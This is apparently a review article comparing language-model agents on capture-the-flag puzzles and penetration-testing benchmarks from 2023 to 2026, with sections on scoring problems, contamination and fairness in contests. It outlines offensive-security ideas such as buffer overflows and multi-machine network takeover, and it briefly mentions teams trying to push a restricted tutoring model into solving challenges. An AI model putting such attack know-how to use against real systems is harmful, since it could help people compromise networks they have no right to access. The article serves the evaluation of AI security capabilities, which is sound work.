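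Binary exploitation puzzles usually require an exact input. In a buffer overflow, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for the user's input but does not check the input's length. Input that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, where it can change what the program does next. An attacker has to know exactly how many bytes lie between the input and the part to be changed, and an error of one byte can ruin the attack. In one CSAW puzzle, there was also a secret value in between, and the program checked whether it had changed. The player first had to get the program to reveal this value, then include it in the input. Players get no credit for a roughly correct explanation, and a crash gives little information about what was wrong.

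The scores give this explanation mixed support. GPT-4 failed all four binary exploitation tasks in InterCode-CTF, but this is weak evidence, since a model that solved 40% of such tasks would still miss all four about 13% of the time. PentestGPT's single success in 50 attempts at picoMini's reverse engineering and binary exploitation puzzles is stronger evidence. At CSAW, GPT-4 did fairly well in binary exploitation, but one of the six puzzles involved a flaw in a readable Python script rather than in a binary.

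Differences in difficulty also distort the comparison between categories. All four CSAW cryptography puzzles were worth at least 450 points, meaning few human teams had solved them, while five of the six reverse engineering puzzles were worth 75 points or less. The models' 0% in cryptography therefore shows only that they could not solve hard puzzles, not how they would have done on easy ones.

### What a short puzzle leaves out

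Much of a penetration tester's work is already done when a CTF puzzle begins. Someone has chosen the target, put the relevant files in one folder and made sure that a solution exists. The automated CSAW prompt even included the category and the number of points, from which a player can infer what kind of flaw to look for and roughly how hard it will be to find.

The puzzles also require the model to remember little. GPT-4 solved its InterCode-CTF tasks within four commands, while PentestGPT needed 19 operations for Hackable II. A model can therefore do well on short puzzles and still lose context on a practice machine. The puzzles also do not test whether a model can decide that one service is a dead end and move to another, because there is usually only one thing to attack.

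Finding the flag proves that a puzzle has been solved. In a test of a client's network, nobody can confirm a possible weakness with a simple yes or no, and the tester must also judge how serious it is and explain it in a report. Puzzles are still useful for measuring single skills that testers need, such as reading code or repairing a file.

### Fair play

Teachers worried that students would use chatbots to collect flags without learning anything. Tann and colleagues warned that chatbots gave players a significant advantage and that students might miss the point of the exercises. Pieterse thought the help was too limited to require changes to contests, but based this on five puzzles and GPT-3.5. The San Francisco player was less concerned about cheating, writing that there is "(almost) no such thing as cheating in CTF", and credited GPT-4 with several flags that the player could not otherwise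 have captured.

Such help matters little to someone who plays for fun, but a teacher who grades students by the flags they capture can no longer tell what the students understand. Lam recommended ChatGPT to beginners for preparation and for explaining concepts, and some teachers have since built models into their courses. *SENSAI* describes a tutoring system that could read a student's terminal and files and helped 2,742 users with hacking exercises.

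CSAW's organisers created a separate contest for the use of models. Teams in 2023 had to show their conversations with the chatbot, but the rules of CSAW's *LLM CTF Attack Competition* (2025) required the model to work through the puzzles with no human interaction.

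## How later agents compare with the 2023 results

Researchers still measure newer agents against the 2023 experiments. They rerun the 100 puzzles of InterCode-CTF, use PentestGPT as a baseline, and score attacks step by step, as *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes for several newer benchmarks. Scores have risen a lot, but researchers often changed the puzzles, the number of attempts or the human operator's role along with the agent, which makes it harder to tell how much of the rise comes from better models.

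### InterCode-CTF after GPT-4

GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in 2023. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CTFAgent, an agent that looks up examples of vulnerable code while the model studies a puzzle, and techniques for exploiting a weakness once the model has found one. CTFAgent can also use interactive programs, which a simple command loop handles badly. These additions raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 39 to 73. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, CTFAgent solved 11 more.

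The best-known result comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%) with up to five attempts at each. Their agent used GPT-4o, which wrote down its reasoning before each command. A second model, o1-preview, wrote a plan partway through. They also tested other combinations:

| Scaffold | Model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved (of 85) |
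|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 loop | GPT-4 | 1 | 40 (47%) |
| 2023 loop | GPT-4 | 10 | 53 (62%) |
| 2023 loop | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 (31%) |
| 2023 loop | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 (51%) |
| 2023 loop | o1-preview | 1 | 49 (58%) |
| New agent | GPT-4o-mini, plan by o1-preview | 5 | 71 (84%) |
| New agent | GPT-4o only | 5 | 79 (93%) |
| New agent | GPT-4o, plan by o1-preview | 5 | 81 (95%) |

Part of the rise comes from leaving out tasks. Turtayev and colleagues excluded 12 that needed internet resources no longer available to the agent, two that required vision, and one whose website had changed. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks both in 2023 and in their rerun, but its score rose from 40% to 47% because only 85 tasks were counted. Their best agent has the highest percentage, but this is not clearly the best result. If the excluded tasks count as failures, the agent solved 81 of 100, slightly fewer than the 84 solved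 by CTFAgent with o1.

GPT-4 solved 13 more tasks with ten attempts than with one. Changing the scaffold made a bigger difference. GPT-4o on its own solved 43 tasks in ten attempts with the 2023 loop and 79 in five attempts with the new agent. Although GPT-4o is the newer model, it scored lower than GPT-4 with the 2023 loop.

Turtayev and colleagues credit the written reasoning with the largest improvement. The 2023 prompt allowed only code, so GPT-4's low score probably understated what the model could do. Other parts of the new agent mattered less. It solved eight fewer tasks when the researchers removed the fixed format for its commands, and four fewer when they cut its turns from 30 to 10.

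The researchers also checked for contamination by asking the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks. It got nine right, seven of them within two turns. The researchers thought those seven tasks might be easy. In another case, the agent visited a website for a different task and submitted that task's flag, which is hard to explain unless the model had seen it in training. Without all nine tasks, the score would still be at least 72 of 76 (95%), but this doesn't correct for solutions that the model only partly remembered.

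The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, reports much lower scores for GPT-4o. OpenAI allowed ten attempts at each of 172 CTF tasks, with security tools and up to 30 rounds per attempt. GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the university-level ones and 1% of the professional ones. Its first ideas were often reasonable, but it frequently failed to change strategy when they didn't work, and it sometimes filled its context window by printing large files. OpenAI's set had no general-skills or forensics categories, so its high-school tasks may have been harder than those in InterCode-CTF. Even so, the gap between 19% and 93% for the same model is a reason to distrust any single score as a measure of a model's ability.

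### GPT-4's score on a home computer

More recent work on InterCode-CTF mostly concerns small models. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained open models on 486 records of successful solutions to other challenges. Their 14-billion-parameter model solved 65 of 91 InterCode-CTF tasks (71.4%) on the first attempt, a stricter test than Palisade's best of five. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) objects that this kind of training only checks whether a record ends with the right flag, so a model could also learn from solutions that reached it by a bad method.

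*unix-ctf* (2026) reports that a small model went from solving 23 of the 100 tasks to solving 32 after reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It solved seven reverse engineering tasks and four cryptography tasks, matching GPT-4's 2023 results in both categories. GPT-4's lead came mainly from the general skills category, where it solved 20 tasks and the small model solved 14.

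In September 2026, Nordio and Lotto tested two of Google's Gemma 4 models that run in less than 6 GB of memory (*Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*). The larger model solved 41% of the tasks with best-of-five scoring and averaged 23% on single attempts, while GPT-4 solved 40% with one attempt at each task. The task sets also differ, since the published Gemma percentages fit a set of 81 tasks and GPT-4's score covers all 100, including some that later researchers considered unsolvable. A model running on a cheap home computer can therefore approach GPT-4's 2023 score, but only with repeated attempts.

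### PentestGPT as a baseline

The original PentestGPT can't run commands, so researchers who compare it with an autonomous agent have to decide what its human operator may do. Three studies from 2026 reached very different results:

| Study | PentestGPT version and model | Target | PentestGPT's result | Newer agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Original, GPT-4o | Seven services on Metasploitable 2 | 13 of 70 runs | 59 of 70 runs |
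| Lovelace and colleagues | Original, Kimi K2.5 | Metasploitable 2, by any route | 5 of 5 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Original, Kimi K2.5 | Bob and Tr0ll | 0 of 3 runs | 6 of 6 runs |
| Deng and colleagues | Version 1.0, GPT-5.2 | 13 benchmark machines | 8 machines | 12 machines |

In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) tested PentestGPT with an operator who could copy and paste text and send simple prompts that followed its feedback. They counted a run as a failure if it needed more than three human interventions. Their own agent averaged about 5 to 17 rounds per service. If copying a command counted as an intervention, PentestGPT could hardly have finished most attacks within the limit, however good its advice was.

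Lovelace and colleagues set no such limit, and their operator ran every command. In their tests, the original PentestGPT broke into the same practice machine every time. Lovelace and colleagues also used a newer model and counted any way in as a success, whereas Li and colleagues tested each service separately and required the agent to copy out a file. The 19% success rate in *APT-Agent* is therefore poor evidence about PentestGPT's ability to plan an attack.

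Li and colleagues also ran the 2023 program from *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* with GPT-4o, and it succeeded in 34 of 70 runs. Moskal and colleagues had reported 37 successes in 70 attempts with GPT-3.5 on the same seven services. The newer model showed no visible improvement, although the later test was harder because it required copying out a file.

On the machines Bob and Tr0ll, the original PentestGPT completed 7 to 9 of 14 sub-tasks before getting stuck. The newer, autonomous version with Claude Opus 4.8 completed all 14 every time. Lovelace and colleagues point out that the model, scaffold, memory and operator's role all changed at once, so their results don't show what caused the improvement.

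Deng and colleagues, who developed PentestGPT, later reran the original tool on their 13 machines and solved five with GPT-4o, seven with GPT-5 and eight with GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. They had also reported eight with GPT-4 in 2023. The scoring may partly explain the lack of improvement, since they allowed three attempts in the rerun instead of five. It is also unclear whether they counted the best of three attempts for GPT-5.2, because they say so in the text but describe the figures as averages in the table's caption. PentestGPT scores from different papers are therefore not interchangeable, even when the machines are the same.

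The rerun also suggests that PentestGPT's original design no longer helps a strong model. GPT-5.2 solved eight machines both with only a command line and with the original PentestGPT. On XBOW, a set of 104 web challenges, it solved 54% with only a command line and 53% with PentestGPT. Beating PentestGPT on a recent model therefore doesn't show that an agent is better than a plain command loop.

Deng and colleagues conclude that differences between scaffolds shrink as models improve. Four of the five tools they tested solved seven or eight machines with GPT-5, compared with four to six with GPT-4o. The fifth, Cochise, solved four with either model. They leave it out when they summarize the narrowing gap, perhaps because its developers built it specifically for Microsoft networks.

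### AutoPentest against a ChatGPT subscription

Henke (2025) compared an autonomous agent, AutoPentest, with the ordinary ChatGPT website rather than with PentestGPT. Both used GPT-4o. AutoPentest had a planner that assigned jobs to specialised workers, and it also had web search, a browser and access to a vulnerability database. In the ChatGPT condition, a person copied commands and output between the website and a terminal.

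In June 2024, Henke compared the agent AutoPentest with ChatGPT operated by a person on three easy HackTheBox machines, giving each approach two hours per machine and counting the best run. AutoPentest completed 13 of 63 sub-tasks (21%) and ChatGPT completed 12 (19%). Neither took over a machine. A difference of one sub-task is no evidence that the agent was better at hacking, although using it did save a person from copying text to and from ChatGPT.

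AutoPentest used $96.20 of model time, while a month of ChatGPT cost $20. A single run accounted for $41.10, mainly because a worker kept repeating failed commands without reporting to the planner. These figures exclude the operator's time, which would make manual use of ChatGPT more expensive.

Both scores are far below GPT-4's in the PentestGPT benchmark, where it completed 71% of the sub-tasks on easy machines. Henke chose machines from November 2023, just after GPT-4o's training data ended, so memorised walkthroughs could not help. But he also divided two of the machines into 26 and 27 sub-tasks, compared with an average of 11 for easy machines in the older benchmark, so a sub-task may represent a different amount of work in each study. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that contamination raised the 2023 scores. Henke often saw GPT-4o choose the right next step and then fail to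 carry it out. The *GPT-4o System Card* also lists poor execution among the model's weaknesses.

### Old puzzles and live contests

Live contests reduce the risk of contamination because nobody has published solutions yet. *CTFusion* (2026) reports results for two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, in five live contests with three attempts per puzzle. The average success rate was 7.1% with GPT-4.1 and lower with two other models. On the older NYU CTF puzzles, the same combinations of agent and model solved 10.6% to 19.4%. Memorisation could explain the drop, but the live puzzles may also have been harder.

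The comparison also casts doubt on claims about scaffolds. D-CIPHER's published score on the NYU puzzles is 19.0%, compared with EnIGMA's 13.5%, and He and colleagues attribute the difference to D-CIPHER's division of work among three agents. But EnIGMA did better in the *CTFusion* tests, where both used the same models.

The models in *CTFusion* were already dated by 2026. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) describes an agent that solved 9 of 30 puzzles with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. Different scaffolds for GPT-5 all solved 19 and differed mainly in cost. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), which gives partial credit on ten challenges, GPT-5.1 Codex Max ranked first but completed only 35% of the intermediate steps, despite being much newer than GPT-4.

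For *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in some of the hardest contests of 2025. In one, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human teams and just behind the team ranked third in the world. GPT-5 competed alongside the human teams, whereas researchers had calculated the ranks of PentestGPT and GPT-4 from old scoreboards. At Cyber Apocalypse, another 2025 contest, AI agents had a 50% chance of solving tasks that took leading human players about 1.3 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.

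By spring 2026, agents were solving most of the puzzles at some major events. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winners of Insomni'hack used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the other three, one came as about eight gigabytes of data, one was a game on a physical console, and one required players to trick the organisers in person. At the DiceCTF qualifier, models solved almost all the binary exploitation puzzles, the category in which GPT-4 had scored zero on InterCode-CTF.

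Benchmarks show a similar pattern. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (October 2025) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 46% on 35 Cybench tasks drawn from professional-level contests, and 75% on a more basic set. Macaulay and colleagues summarise a February 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which the best models solved nearly all of the medium-to-hard challenges and a substantial share of the hardest ones. The Institute also found that the length of cybersecurity task a model can complete reliably had been doubling every few months.

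The hardest contests remained difficult for AI for longer. In April 2026, Include Security wrote in *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) that AI could not solve most challenges at hxp or DEF CON on its own. However, it acknowledged that its examples were ageing, and agents had apparently already solved hxp's cryptography puzzles in December 2025. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark used AI agents, but the best human team still came out ahead.

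### New machines and practice networks

The strongest evidence from whole machines comes from HackTheBox's Season 8 contest, held from May to August 2025. Deng and colleagues entered PentestGPT v2, a redesigned agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1. It compromised 10 of 13 newly released machines and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. It solved all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two rated "insane". Participants could not look up solutions during the season, so this result is more reliable than v2's 12 of 13 on the old benchmark. It is also far better than the original tool's five of ten active machines in 2023, although both the model and the scaffold had changed.

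Later tests also covered networks of several machines, which the 2023 experiments had left out. GOAD (Game of Active Directory) is a practice version of a company network with five Windows machines. An attacker has to find passwords on one machine and use them on the next. PentestGPT v2 took over four machines, while the older tools took over at most two. PentestGPT v2 also identified the attack for the fifth machine but ran out of tokens before it could finish. A typical run took about three hours and cost $28.50 in model fees.

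Nobody defends GOAD, which is an important difference from a client's network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that CTFs may be close to saturation, where agents solve nearly everything and the scores stop being informative. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's report on Claude Mythos Preview as a sign that practice networks without defenders may soon follow, and recommends tests with active defenders. Include Security also finds that success in CTFs carries over less well to professional assessments.

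### Memory, planning or missing knowledge

Most of the failures recorded in 2023 still occur in some form. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs of five tools. In 42% of them, the agent had a sensible approach but lacked a tool or some knowledge, used a tool wrongly, or misread its output. In the other 58%, the agent had what it needed but still failed. It forgot earlier findings (18%), committed to one route too soon (16%), misjudged when to stop exploring and attack (12%), or failed to connect the steps of an attack (12%).

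Better tools mainly help with short tasks. When Deng and colleagues gave the original PentestGPT instructions for tools it lacked, its score on the web challenges rose from 27% to 38%. They then built PentestGPT v2 in stages with GPT-5.2:

| Set-up | Web challenges (104) | Practice machines (13) | GOAD machines (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
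| With better tools and planning | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With better tools, planning and memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The planner scores each route by how many steps seem to remain, how strong the evidence is, how full the context window is and how often attempts have failed. The agent explores further if a route looks difficult, attacks if it looks easy, and drops it if it still looks hopeless after three attempts.

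PentestGPT v2 got further than the original PentestGPT on Falafel, a hard machine that no model solved in 2023. The original extracted scrambled passwords from the database and failed 47 times to crack them. PentestGPT v2 stopped trying to crack them, looked up the unusual format of one scrambled password, and found a flaw that let it log in without knowing the original password. Planning and reference material both contributed, so this example doesn't show how much each one helped.

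Planning let the agent solve two more practice machines, and adding memory let it solve one more, but these differences are too small to show which matters more. The order in which planning and memory were added also affects the result, because the researchers never tested memory without the new planner.

Lovelace and colleagues tested memory more directly by giving the autonomous PentestGPT a record of everything it had already examined. The record didn't raise its success rate, but the agent had already solved all three machines without it, and losing an earlier result had never caused it to repeat a task.

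Claude Opus 5 then attempted a longer machine, HackTheBox's Enigma, with no extra record. All three runs used up their 60 decisions without gaining any access. Each created more than 50 tasks to explore or test the same two parts of the target. Two runs never tried to exploit anything, and the third made four unsuccessful attempts. The agent never repeated a task with the same goal, so it had not forgotten its findings. It kept dividing the problem into smaller questions when it should have chosen an attack. This is nearly the opposite of the problem in 2023, when models tended to stay on one service for too long, but in both cases the models misjudged which task to do next.

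Memory seems to matter more for weaker models. In the *APT-Agent* experiments with GPT-4o, removing a short log of earlier commands reduced successful runs from 59 to 46 out of 70. Li and colleagues also say that the log cut the average number of rounds needed to copy out a file on one service from 52 to 3, but 52 is above their own limit of 30 rounds.

Nordio and Lotto tried to keep clutter out of a small model's memory by giving each attempt a fresh conversation and passing only a summary to a planner. With the larger Gemma model, this method solved 39% of tasks, about as many as four plain attempts (38%), but used a fifth fewer tokens. The smaller model did better with plain retries, so separating planning from execution helped only when the model could plan well enough. PentestGPT had shown the same pattern with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

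Models often have the knowledge they need but fail to apply it. Ji and colleagues wrote 3,992 questions based on published CTF solutions. Models did well on multiple-choice questions but poorly when they had to work out which technique suited a situation. Happe and colleagues had already seen this problem when they gave GPT-4-Turbo a hacking guide.

Some failures do come from missing knowledge. PlayerTwo, the only benchmark machine that PentestGPT v2 failed to solve, uses a custom communication format with no public documentation. The agent abandoned the correct route after three attempts because its planner could not distinguish an unfamiliar problem from one it had no chance of solving.

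Invented commands also persisted for a while. In *APT-Agent* test runs, GPT-4o called for 53 Metasploit attack modules, and 16 of them (30%) did not exist. A program that compared each name with a list of real modules corrected 10 of the 16. This error is easier to fix than poor planning because a program can detect it without analysing the attack.

### Effects on competitions

There is now more evidence for teachers' concern in 2023 that students would use chatbots to collect flags. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's platform for security contests. From 2023, and especially in 2026, scores became unusually close together, participants solved challenges faster, and new players' results diverged from those of returning players. The timing suggests that AI was responsible, but solve times alone can't prove what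 a particular player used. The study also found early signs that people were leaving agents to play unsupervised.

The organisers of a beginners' contest told Macaulay and colleagues that language models were not much help and that no AI policy was necessary. Afterwards, the researchers built an agent that downloaded all the challenges and solved 20 of them in under ten minutes. Money has also become an advantage. At a European contest in October 2025, one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on model use.

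The researchers argue that organisers must decide what a contest is for before they can decide whether to allow AI. An agent is a reasonable tool if the aim is to find the fastest route to a flag, but it defeats the purpose if the aim is to train people or measure their skill. The researchers interviewed only three experienced players and organisers, too few to represent the community. One player accepted AI that explains a concept but thought agents ruined competitions. Another had meant to learn cryptography but didn't bother once a model could do it for him. A challenge designer compared banning AI to banning calculators, but worried that young players were skipping the hours of practice that build understanding.

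Chatbots can still help beginners. In one contest, a newer player was stuck on a puzzle that accepted only printable characters as input. An AI assistant named the type of problem and suggested a general approach without giving away the flag, which kept the player working on it. At another event, the organisers had less success with a limited model that could explain ideas but not solve challenges. Many teams tried to make it solve them anyway, failed and lost interest.

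Macaulay and colleagues recommend separate divisions for people and AI, puzzles that are harder to automate, activity records that organisers use to investigate suspicious results, and a shared code of conduct. Separate divisions need proper rewards. One event's human-only division attracted few entrants because there was little to win. Making programs harder to read is a poor defence because it hinders people more than models. Other organisers have made AI part of the contest. In March 2026, the student competition iCTF introduced challenges about AI agents, according to the ACTION Institute's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026).
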